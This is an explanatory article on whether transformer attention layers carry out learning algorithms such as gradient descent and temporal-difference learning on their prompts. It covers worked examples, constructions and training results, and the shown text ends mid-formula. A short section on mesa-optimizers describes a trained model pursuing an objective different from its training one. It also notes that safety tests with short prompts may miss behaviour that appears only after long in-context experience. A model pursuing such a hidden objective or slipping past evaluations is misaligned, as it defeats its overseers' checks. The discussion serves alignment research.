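# Can transformer attention run a reinforcement learning algorithm on its prompt?

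## The question and the concepts it needs

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Training sets its weights, which then stay fixed. Even so, a transformer can improve at an unfamiliar task as its prompt fills with examples or experience, which researchers call in-context learning. In-context reinforcement learning is the case where the prompt holds states, actions and rewards, and the network must predict values or choose actions. One explanation for the improvement is that the network's attention layers carry out a learning algorithm while they process the prompt.

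Suppose a prompt records four steps in an unknown environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, left and right:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0 | B |
| B | right | 1 | A |
| A | right | 0 | A |
| B | left | 0 | A |

The prompt ends with a query: the current state is A, so which action is best?

The answer is left. Neither action earns an immediate reward in A, but left leads to B, where right earns a reward of 1. A network that only averaged the rewards following each action would wrongly choose right, which averages 0.5, over left, which averages 0. Some part of the computation has to credit the reward at B to the action that leads there. Many reinforcement learning algorithms do this by fitting the parameters of a function that scores each action in each state. Does a transformer fit something like those parameters to the four rows, or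 does it reach its answer another way, such as task inference? Task inference means recognising which familiar task the prompt comes from and applying a solution already stored in the weights.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the learning-algorithm explanation as a hypothesis. A great many networks could satisfy it, because the algorithm inside the network may be "known or unknown" and the survey's definition of a reinforcement learning algorithm includes imitation learning, where a learner copies demonstrated behaviour. Asking about fitted parameters is more demanding, because the explanation must then specify particular intermediate quantities that researchers can look for.

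### Values and temporal difference errors

The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. A transition is one step of experience, written (s, a, r, s′).

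The discounted return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

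Policy evaluation means estimating the value of a fixed policy. Control means finding a better policy, which requires comparing actions. A value function can rank the actions in a state only if we also know where each one leads. A Q-function ranks them directly, and the greedy choice is the action with the largest Q(s,a).

When there are too many states and actions for a table, the learner approximates:

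Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

Here φ(s,a) is a vector of features describing the state and action, and the vector w holds the Q-function's parameters. In the example above, φ can be a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the relevant state–action pair and 0 elsewhere, which makes w a table of four estimates. When features overlap, learning from one pair also changes the estimates for others.

Learning proceeds from the temporal difference (TD) error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current state. For Q-learning, the best-known control algorithm of this family, *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) gives the error in a form that becomes, with linear features,

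δ = r + γ maxₐ′ w·φ(s′,a′) − w·φ(s,a)

and the update is

w ← w + α δ φ(s,a)

where α is a step size. If a transition turns out better than the current estimate implied, δ is positive and the estimate for that state and action goes up. The maximum over a′ is what makes this a control method, because it values the next state by the best action there. For policy evaluation the maximum drops out and the features describe states alone: δ = r + γw·φ(s′) − w·φ(s), and w moves by αδφ(s). Neither rule is ordinary gradient descent. The target r + γ(…) itself depends on w, and the update ignores that dependence, so the literature speaks of a semi-gradient method.

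Running Q-learning on the four transitions, in order, with w starting at zero, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, gives these estimates:

| State, action | After one pass | After two passes | Exact optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0.225 | 4.74 |
| A, right | 0 | 0.101 | 4.26 |
| B, left | 0 | 0.101 | 4.26 |
| B, right | 0.5 | 0.851 | 5.26 |

After the first pass, the estimate at B reflects the reward, but the two actions in A are still tied. The second pass carries the reward back one step and breaks the tie in favour of left. The estimates now rank the actions correctly, though they are still far from the exact values. A network that learned this way would therefore need several rounds of computation, which a transformer's layers could supply.

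Q-learning is guaranteed to converge, under certain assumptions, when it keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, but it may diverge with approximation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning with w as the weights of a whole neural network, which training changes. Under the in-context hypothesis, the transformer's own weights stay fixed, and w would exist only in the network's activity while it processes one prompt. w need not appear there as an explicit list of numbers, as long as the network's predictions change as they would if w were being updated.

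### Tokens and attention

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. In a language model, a token is a piece of text. In agents built for reinforcement learning, one token may hold a whole transition (state, action, reward and next state stacked together) or just the last action, the reward and the new state. Language models receive the same material as text. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a set-up that uses a fixed template to write each past trajectory and its reward into a frozen model's prompt.

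A forward pass is one run of the network from prompt to output, layer by layer. The backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, happens only in training. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through all the layers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Later layers can use the information that earlier layers added, so a multi-step calculation could take place within a single forward pass.

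Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token i, with vector xᵢ, the layer computes a query qᵢ = W_q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_k xᵢ and a value vector vᵢ = W_v xᵢ. The three matrices are part of the network's weights, and the value vector has nothing to do with value in the reinforcement learning sense. Softmax attention, the standard kind, gives token i the output

outᵢ = Σⱼ [exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)] vⱼ

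leaving aside a constant that usually scales the inner products. The weights in square brackets are positive and sum to one, so the output is an average of value vectors, tilted towards tokens whose keys match the query. Linear attention uses the raw inner products instead:

outᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ

These weights can be negative, and they need not sum to anything in particular.

Proofs often use linear attention because its output resembles the arithmetic of learning. An update to w sums feature vectors multiplied by errors, and a prediction is the inner product of w with the query's features. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to construct a transformer whose layers reproduce successive TD updates for policy evaluation. Language models generally use softmax attention, and their attention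 layers alternate with layers that process each token separately, so a theorem about linear attention does not automatically apply to them.

### Recurrent networks that adapted with frozen weights

The idea that a network with fixed weights can contain a learning procedure is older than the transformer. In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks on families of related prediction problems. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. After training, the networks could improve on new problems without changing their weights. In 2016 two groups extended this to reinforcement learning.

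In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network across many randomly generated environments. At each step the network received the state, the last action, the reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. Its hidden state carried over between episodes in the same environment and was reset for each new environment. Training maximised the total reward over all the episodes in an environment, so early exploration was worthwhile if it led to more reward later. *RL²* describes this as a slow algorithm that sets the weights and a fast one whose progress is stored in the hidden state.

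They compared the network with hand-designed algorithms. One test used multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. With 5 options and 10 choices, the network collected an average reward of 6.7. An approximation of the Gittins index, a method with optimality guarantees for bandits, collected 6.6, and random choice collected 5.0. With 50 options and 500 choices, the network collected 438.9, less than the Gittins approximation's 463.7. The same pattern appeared in random Markov decision processes with ten states and five actions. The network beat the best hand-designed method after 10 episodes, 156.2 to 150.2, but trailed it after 100 episodes, 1,913.7 to 1,973.9.

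Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, ran similar experiments with a different recurrent network and training algorithm. On new two-armed bandits, with its weights fixed, their network lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from its inputs and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance, so the network's choices depended on the rewards it received. They also stressed that the learned procedure can differ sharply from the algorithm that trained the weights, for example in how fast it learns and how it explores. Training a transformer by TD learning therefore does not guarantee that it will perform TD learning itself.

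### Mesa-optimizers

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the objective the mesa-optimizer uses in its own search is the mesa-objective.

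"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a network might become an optimiser without anyone intending it, and that the objective it pursues, called the mesa-objective, might differ from the one used in training. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might competently navigate to red objects instead.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the two 2016 projects were the closest existing machine learning research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. A transformer that fitted Q-function parameters to its prompt and then chose the highest-scoring action would come close to meeting their definition, since it would compare options by an internal score. Policy evaluation is a weaker case because it estimates values without selecting an action. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023)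 uses the term more broadly, for a network that fits a small predictive model to its prompt by gradient steps. Reducing prediction error in this way does not by itself give the network a goal in the world. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that concerned them.

If a network learns from rewards in its prompt, its policy can keep changing even when its weights are fixed. A safety test with short prompts may miss behaviour that appears only after long experience. It also matters which signal in the prompt the network treats as reward.

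### Capacity, emergence and use

Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without running any algorithm. Claims about transformers conflate three separate matters and need the same caution.

Capacity is whether attention can compute the algorithm at all. Showing this requires a construction, which is an explicit choice of weights, and a proof that the resulting network computes the update. Theorems that large enough networks can approximate any function are not enough, because they concern the match between inputs and outputs, not how the network computes from layer to layer. Constructions exist for policy evaluation, and the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) cites work by Liang and Lai showing that transformers can represent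 computations resembling policy improvement.

The question of emergence is whether training finds such weights. To answer it, researchers have to train networks from ordinary starting points, compare the results with the construction, and ideally explain why training ends up there. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction between how the learned parameters could enable reinforcement learning in the forward pass and why standard training would produce them. The training objective makes a large difference, because success is less surprising if the network had to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm's behaviour than if it only had to earn reward or predict values by any means available.

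The bandit experiments in *RL²* show that an architecture can have the capacity for a policy that does not emerge from training by reward. The reward-trained network fell short of the Gittins index on the hardest problems. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate the index's choices, and it matched the index's performance, so the architecture could represent a better policy than the one training by reward had found.

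A trained model uses the algorithm if it relies on it when it answers. Improvement with a longer prompt is too weak a test of use. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* and the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues both argue that a learning process in the forward pass is the only plausible explanation for such improvement on unseen tasks. This is a fair argument against the model giving one memorised answer for every task, but it does not identify the learning process.

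Changing the prompt gives more information. The survey on non-stationarity proposes keeping the current observation the same, varying the experience before it, and checking whether the policy changes as the new experience implies it should. In the four-row example, moving the reward of 1 from right in B to right in A should change the best action in A from left to right. Q-learning passes this test, as does task inference if training covered both environments. The crude average of rewards gives the correct action for the altered prompt, though it failed on the original. These behavioural tests can eliminate candidates if the candidates would choose different actions on the prompts used.

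To show that a model uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, researchers have to find the quantities the algorithm requires inside the model, such as value estimates and temporal-difference (TD) errors, and then alter them during a forward pass. They have to alter them because the model may encode a number that correlates with the TD error without using it. If the model does rely on the algorithm, raising the internal TD error for one transition should change later value estimates and the chosen action by roughly the amount the update rule predicts.

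## How an attention layer takes a gradient step on examples in the prompt

The constructions for reinforcement learning build on a result about regression, where the prompt gives the correct answers directly. The prompt contains N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), each an input vector and a number called its label. Every label in a prompt follows the same hidden rule, y = w·x, but w differs between prompts. The prompt ends with an unlabeled input, and the network has to predict its label.

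*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers on prompts like these, with 20-dimensional inputs, and compared them with least squares, which picks the w that minimizes the squared error on the examples. No estimator does better on this noiseless problem. The transformers' predictions were very similar to those of least squares. One of several ways a network could make such predictions is gradient descent, which improves a guess for w step by step, and a single attention layer can carry out one step.

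### The weights that perform the step

Take the halved mean squared error of a guess w on the examples:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One gradient step with step size α changes w by

Δw = (α/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

so each example moves w along its own input vector, in proportion to the current error on that example. For any new input x, the prediction then changes by

Δw·x = (α/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

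The right-hand side has the same form as linear attention, which sums value vectors weighted by inner products of keys and queries. If the keys and queries hold inputs and the value vectors hold errors, the attention sum is the change in the prediction.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, turned this observation into explicit weights. Each example is one token, with the input and the label stacked in one vector. The final token holds the unlabelled input x and, in its label entry, −w₀·x, where w₀ is the initial guess. If w₀ is zero, so is that entry. An appendix to the preprint, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), spells out the matrices, which give each part of the layer the following content:

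| Part of the layer | Input entries | Label entry |
|---|---|---|
| Key of example i | xᵢ | 0 |
| Query of any token | that token's x | 0 |
| Value vector of example i | 0 | w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ |

A projection matrix then multiplies the attention output by α/N. The result is −Δw·x, which the layer adds to the label entry of the token with input x. The final token's label entry changes from −w₀·x to −(w₀ + Δw)·x, which is the negative of the prediction after one gradient step. Multiplying by −1 at the end recovers the prediction.

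The layer applies the same operation to the examples, changing each label from yᵢ to yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as updating the data instead of the weights. Both give the same squared error, because subtracting Δw·xᵢ from the label changes the difference between label and prediction by the same amount as adding it to the prediction. With w₀ = 0, each label entry now holds the original label minus the prediction made with the updated w. A second layer with identical weights can therefore take the second gradient step.

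The network doesn't have to store w or Δw, because the layer only has to compute how the update would change the prediction at x. The prompt determines the update, given an initial guess w₀ and a step size α that are stored in the trained weights. The construction excludes the final token from the keys and value vectors, since otherwise its prediction would enter the sum as if it were a label.

### A worked example

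Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. The hidden weight is 2, so the correct answer is 6. The initial weight is 0 and the step size is 0.2, so α/N is 0.1.

In the first layer, the query 3 has inner products of 3 and 6 with the keys 1 and 2. The label entries of the value vectors are −2 and −4. The layer adds 0.1 × (3 × −2 + 6 × −4) = −3 to the final token, and the prediction becomes 3. It also adds 0.1 × (1 × −2 + 2 × −4) = −1 to the first example's label, reducing it from 2 to 1, and −2 to the second's, reducing it from 4 to 2. The next layer repeats the calculation on the reduced labels.

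| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label entry for x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Label entry for x = 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Label entry for the final token, x = 3 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Prediction for x = 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Weight that ordinary gradient descent would have | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row appears nowhere in the network, but we can infer it by changing the final input and measuring how fast the prediction changes with it. A researcher who searched the network for a stored value of 1.5 might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the network had not performed gradient descent.

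### Softmax, separate tokens and non-linear features

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), published at about the same time, gives a different construction for a standard transformer with softmax attention. It first shows that one transformer layer can move numbers between tokens, multiply matrices, divide, or apply a linear map with an offset. It then chains nine such operations into a gradient step on a single example. This network does write w into its hidden vectors and overwrites it with the updated version. A longer method uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix when one example arrives, to compute the exact least-squares solution with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). For inputs of dimension d, the gradient step needs hidden vectors of size proportional to d, and the Sherman–Morrison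 update needs hidden vectors of size proportional to d².

The simpler, one-layer construction depends on linear attention and is hard to reproduce with softmax. In the worked example, a softmax head would average the labels 2 and 4 with positive weights, so its output would lie between 2 and 4 both for the input 3, where the answer is 6, and for the input −3, where the answer is −6. No fixed rescaling could correct both outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single trained softmax head could not match a gradient step, but that adding a second head helped a great deal. For small inner products a, exp(a) is roughly 1 + a, and subtracting one head from another can cancel the unwanted 1. The trained heads had weights of opposite sign that did almost exactly this, though the layer still had trouble matching the loss of gradient descent.

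Softmax is less of a problem when prompts are very long. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, as the prompt grows, the output of a suitable softmax head points in the same direction as one gradient step from zero. The output's magnitude also depends on the query, so it matches the gradient step only up to a scale factor. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares how the two kinds of attention train, and finds that results for linear attention carry over to softmax attention when prompts are long. Neither result covers a prompt as short as the four-transition one in the first section.

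Another assumption is that an input and its label share a token. In most regression experiments and in text, they are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one attention layer can copy each label into the preceding token, after which the next layer can take the gradient step. They trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, and it matched one gradient step, not two. Training took about ten times as long. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output for each token became sensitive to the token next to it but not to the others, as copying would produce. They could not train this network with linear attention in the first layer and had to use softmax there, so softmax seems to help with the copying even though it hinders the gradient step.

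Attention can also fit rules that are nonlinear in x. Transformer layers that process each token separately can first turn x into a vector of features, m(x), and attention can then fit a linear rule to those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, and the trained transformer closely matched a network whose last layer had taken one gradient step. The linear Q-function w·φ(s,a) has the same structure, with φ(s,a) in place of m(x). Retrieved documents in the prompt can also supply the examples. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proves an equivalence with one gradient step for this case, in a linear setting that it explicitly distinguishes from real retrieval systems.

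### Whether training finds the gradient step

The results so far show only that an attention layer can take a gradient step. To test whether it learns to do so, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs, generating new tasks at every training step. They compared it with their construction, using the step size that worked best on 10,000 tasks. The two had identical losses and nearly identical predictions. After the researchers corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained weights also matched the construction, and the average of the two sets of weights performed as well as either. When the inputs were larger than in training, the performance of the trained layer and the gradient step deteriorated together. Although the layer had trained for only one application, it kept reducing the error over 50 repeated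 applications once the researchers scaled each update by 0.75.

This evidence is unusually direct because researchers can compare every relevant weight in such a small network. But the outcome could have been an accident of these runs. Three groups studied the training problem mathematically in 2023: Ahn, Cheng and colleagues in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*; Zhang, Frei and Bartlett in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*; and Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. The theorems in the table below all concern a single linear attention layer with one head, and an average over unlimited random prompts.

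| | Inputs | Hidden w | Label noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | Normal, equal variance in all directions | Normal, equal variance | Yes | The lowest training loss corresponds to one gradient step from zero |
| Ahn and colleagues | Normal, any covariance | Normal, equal variance | No | A preconditioned gradient step attains the lowest training loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | Normal, any covariance | Normal, equal variance | No | Training reaches such a solution from suitable starting weights |

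The first two theorems describe the best solution but leave open whether training reaches it. Zhang and colleagues proved that it does under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, if the starting weights are small and follow a special pattern with most entries at zero. The proof does not cover the usual random initialisation of a transformer.

A preconditioned step multiplies the gradient by a matrix before changing w, so that the step can be longer in directions where the inputs vary little. For inputs whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d (the variances along its main directions), Ahn and colleagues found that the optimal layer multiplies the gradient in direction i by

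1 / [ ((n+1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ ]

where n is the number of examples in a training prompt. With many examples this approaches 1/λᵢ, which is exactly the correction that makes one step reach the true w. With few examples the extra terms shorten the step, because a small sample is an unreliable guide. Zhang and colleagues arrived at the same formula.

The mean squared input in the worked example is 2.5. If we treat this as the variance of a normal distribution with mean zero, the formula gives a step size of 0.2 for prompts with two examples, which is the value used above. For very long prompts, it gives 0.4. Since the average of x times y is 5, a step size of 0.4 takes the weight from 0 to 2 in one layer.

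But the layer stores this number in its trained weights and does not recalculate it for each prompt. If the inputs double, so that the pairs are (2, 4) and (4, 8), the average of x times y becomes 20, and a step of 0.4 gives a weight of 8, four times too large. Prompt length causes a related error. A layer trained on two-example prompts keeps its step of 0.2, so as the test prompt grows, the layer approaches only half the correct weight. In the general bound of Zhang and colleagues, one part of the error shrinks like 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt. Another part shrinks like 1/N², where N is the length of the training prompts, and remains however long the test prompt becomes.

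Zhang and colleagues also trained the layer on prompts with varying input distributions, and it still failed when the distribution shifted. Larger, non-linear transformers performed better under these shifts, especially when their training was varied. The one-layer solution therefore estimates the relation between inputs and labels from the prompt, but relies on an input distribution learned during training.

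Gradient descent emerges here largely because of the architecture. Least squares requires the inverse of a matrix that depends on the prompt, but one linear attention layer can only add and multiply. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear rule relating inputs to labels with non-linear ones, including random neural networks of any depth, and the optimal layer still performed one gradient step on a linear regression problem. A network that can compute more functions may learn a different algorithm.

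Two papers by Hagiwara give an example. Both study regression with one input variable and add layer normalisation, which divides each token's vector by its own spread, an operation that linear attention lacks. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, constructed a network that approximates the least-squares formula directly, with no gradient steps, and reported that a trained network mainly used this solution. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) extends the construction to masked attention. Both experiments trained the network to output the least-squares estimate itself, with a penalty that favoured few non-zero weights. This training target makes the result less surprising, but the result still shows that a small change in architecture can make it possible for a network to learn a direct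 formula.

### What larger trained networks compute

Akyürek and colleagues studied standard transformers of up to 16 layers. With eight-dimensional inputs and noiseless labels, their best model's predictions matched those of least squares to within a squared difference of 0.01, and were much further from those of one gradient step or of averaging the nearest examples. When the prompt had fewer examples than the inputs had dimensions, many weight vectors fitted the examples perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest vector, which least squares conventionally picks. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the model matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

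The algorithm that best matched the model's predictions changed with the number of layers. A one-layer model was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. Several procedures lead to the least-squares solution, so matching predictions don't show which procedure the model uses.

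Akyürek and colleagues used probes, which are small separate networks trained to recover a given quantity from the hidden vectors. On four-dimensional problems, they probed for the moment vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the sum that appears in the first gradient step, and for the least-squares weight vector. Probes recovered the moment vector at about layer 7 and the weight vector at about layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would use them. Probes for the moment vector did significantly worse on a control model trained with the same w in every prompt, which did not have to learn w from the examples.

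The result fits the learning-algorithm explanation only loosely. Linear probes did worse than probes with a hidden layer, so the network encodes these quantities less linearly than the constructions do. A probe with a hidden layer may also compute part of them itself. Akyürek and colleagues read the quantities without altering them, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses them.

Language models train on a different task, predicting each next token in a sequence. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* extends the gradient-step explanation to this task, using sequences from dynamical systems, in which a rule produces each state from the one before. Each pair of consecutive states can serve as an input and its label, so no one has to label examples. The network would first assemble these pairs and then fit a predictor to them.

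The trained softmax transformers behaved much as this account predicts. A linear probe could recover the next state from the hidden vectors, more accurately in later layers and later in the sequence. As the context got longer, the prediction error of a seven-layer network fell in almost the same way as that of seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to match the transformer, so the similarity is less likely to be a result of curve-fitting. It held for linear systems with partly hidden states and for non-linear systems that the network could observe in full. These sequences were synthetic, and the evidence on language models trained on ordinary text is more disputed, as a later section discusses.

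### Depth as the number of updates

If each layer performs one update, a network's depth limits how much it can learn in one forward pass. In the worked example, each layer halves the remaining error, so ten layers would bring the prediction to within 0.006 of the correct answer. Most problems converge more slowly. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the step size is 1. One layer removes the error in the first direction, but the error in the second shrinks by only 1 per cent per layer and takes 69 layers to halve. Plain gradient descent converges slowly on such problems, which are called ill-conditioned.

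Trained multi-layer networks do better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their linear attention networks beat the same number of gradient steps, and that a variant they named GD++ described them well. In GD++ each layer also transforms the inputs,

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

where I is the identity matrix, X contains the inputs in the prompt and γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which makes the problem better conditioned for the next layer. A five-layer network matched GD++ almost perfectly once each layer had its own step size and its own γ. Averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked, so the evidence for deep networks comes mainly from matching predictions.

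The theory is weaker for deep networks too. Ahn and colleagues proved that L preconditioned gradient steps correspond to critical points of the training loss for L layers, where the slope of the loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. These points need not be minima. The theorem also applies only when many of the weights are fixed at zero. For a less restricted set of weights, a critical point corresponds to a generalised form of GD++. In experiments with three layers and five-dimensional inputs, training converged to the predicted weights and a loss near zero, but the researchers had fixed the same weights at zero.

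#### Looped networks and generated tokens

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, which resembles an algorithm more closely than a stack of different layers does. According to the review in *Context Collapse* (2026), Yang and colleagues found that looped models matched much deeper ordinary ones on tasks such as sparse regression and fitting decision trees, often with far fewer weights. According to the same review, *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) found that for linear regression, the trained block performs one preconditioned gradient step per loop, with a preconditioner close to the inverse of the input covariance.

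More loops should give better predictions, but the original proof did not show this. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the proof's bound on the looped model's error was no better than the error of a single step. It proves a stronger bound, under which two loops already beat one layer and the error can become arbitrarily small once the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input dimension.

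*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) tested how depth affects looped models on logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two classes. It trained models with 5, 10 and 20 iterations on prompts with 60 examples and 20-dimensional inputs. Models with more iterations reached lower losses faster. Training compared the models' output with the true weight vector, which provides more information than labels alone. The results are therefore weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce the same iterations.

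A model can also take more gradient steps by writing intermediate tokens before its answer, known as chain of thought. Each generated token is added to the prompt, and the model runs a new forward pass over the longer sequence. In the 2025 paper on chain of thought, these tokens hold successive estimates of w, so even a one-layer network can take several gradient steps, and the estimates are visible in the output. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) applies the same approach to reinforcement learning, again with linear attention.

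#### Evidence for faster methods

Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which for regression means how the inputs vary together. Iterative Newton's method builds up an estimate M of the inverse of the input covariance matrix S by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

and multiplies the result by the average of yᵢxᵢ to obtain w. In the worked example S is 2.5 and the average is 5. Starting from M = 0.2, which gives the same weight as the first gradient step, the two methods compare as follows:

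| Prediction for x = 3 | First estimate | One more update | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Iterative Newton | 3 | 4.5 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error each time. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, extracted a prediction from each successive layer of trained transformers and compared the sequence with the steps of gradient descent and Newton's method. The predictions improved at a rate similar to Newton's method, with each middle layer matching about three Newton iterations. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match the layers. The transformers also succeeded on ill-conditioned prompts, where gradient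 descent converges slowly.

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations in k layers plus a fixed number of extra layers. The trained networks progressed about three times as fast as this construction, so the construction cannot fully describe what they do. The match in speed is good evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because other second-order methods can progress at similar rates.

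Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that two layers of linear attention alone can perform a Newton step for inverting a matrix. By adding layers that process each token separately, they extended second-order methods to logistic regression, where the number of extra layers grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

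It is hard to tell from a network's depth how many updates it performs. A gradient step takes one layer in von Oswald's construction and nine in Akyürek's, and copying labels may take up a layer. The transformers of Fu and colleagues performed several Newton iterations in a single layer. An experiment that looks for a particular algorithm by checking for one update per layer could easily miss it.

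### Layers with a built-in learning rule

Architects can also design the learning rule into the layer, so that training does not have to discover it. Von Oswald and colleagues built on an earlier example by Schlag and colleagues from 2021, a variant of linear attention that follows the delta rule. The layer keeps a matrix W as it moves through the prompt, and for each token with key k and value vector v it computes

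W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

where β is a step size. This is a gradient step on one example. With β = 0.2 and the pairs from the worked example, the first token changes the weight from 0 to 0.4 and the second changes it to 1.68, for a prediction of 5.04. The number of updates now grows with the length of the prompt, and one layer can perform thousands.

In MesaNet, which von Oswald and others introduced in 2025, each layer takes more computation because at every token it fully solves a regularised least-squares problem over the keys and values so far, instead of taking a single gradient step. Researchers know in advance that each layer fits a linear model to its context, and they can read the fitted model from the layer's state. But what the keys and values represent still depends on training, so the layer may be fitting something quite different from the labels or rewards a researcher has in mind.

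In the constructions above, the weights determine the algorithm and the prompt supplies only data, but the prompt can also determine the algorithm. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a small softmax attention network with one fixed set of weights can emulate many algorithms, including gradient descent for linear regression, if the prompt suitably encodes the algorithm's parameters. The proof specifies those prompts by hand, so it shows what the network can do when given them, but ordinary text or a record of an agent's experience may never contain anything like them.

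## How attention estimates a value function from the prompt

Every example in a regression prompt includes the correct answer, but a transition in a record of experience doesn't include the value of its state. That value depends on all the rewards that follow the state, and the transition contains only one of them. TD learning uses the learner's own estimate of the next state's value, w·φ(s′), in place of the rest, so its target, r + γw·φ(s′), changes whenever w does.

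An attention layer built for regression corrects each stored label for the change in the prediction and otherwise treats the label as fixed. In TD, the target also changes, by γΔw·φ(s′), so the layer must correct for that too. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found weights that let linear attention make both corrections in policy evaluation.

### The prompt and the weights

The prompt contains n transitions, one per token, and a final token for the state whose value the network must estimate. With d features per state, each token has 2d + 1 entries:

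| Part of the token | Transition i, from sᵢ to sᵢ′ with reward rᵢ | Final token, for state s |
|---|---|---|
| First d entries | φ(sᵢ) | φ(s) |
| Next d entries | γφ(sᵢ′) | 0 |
| Last entry | rᵢ | 0 |

Let Z be the matrix whose columns are these tokens. Each layer computes

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

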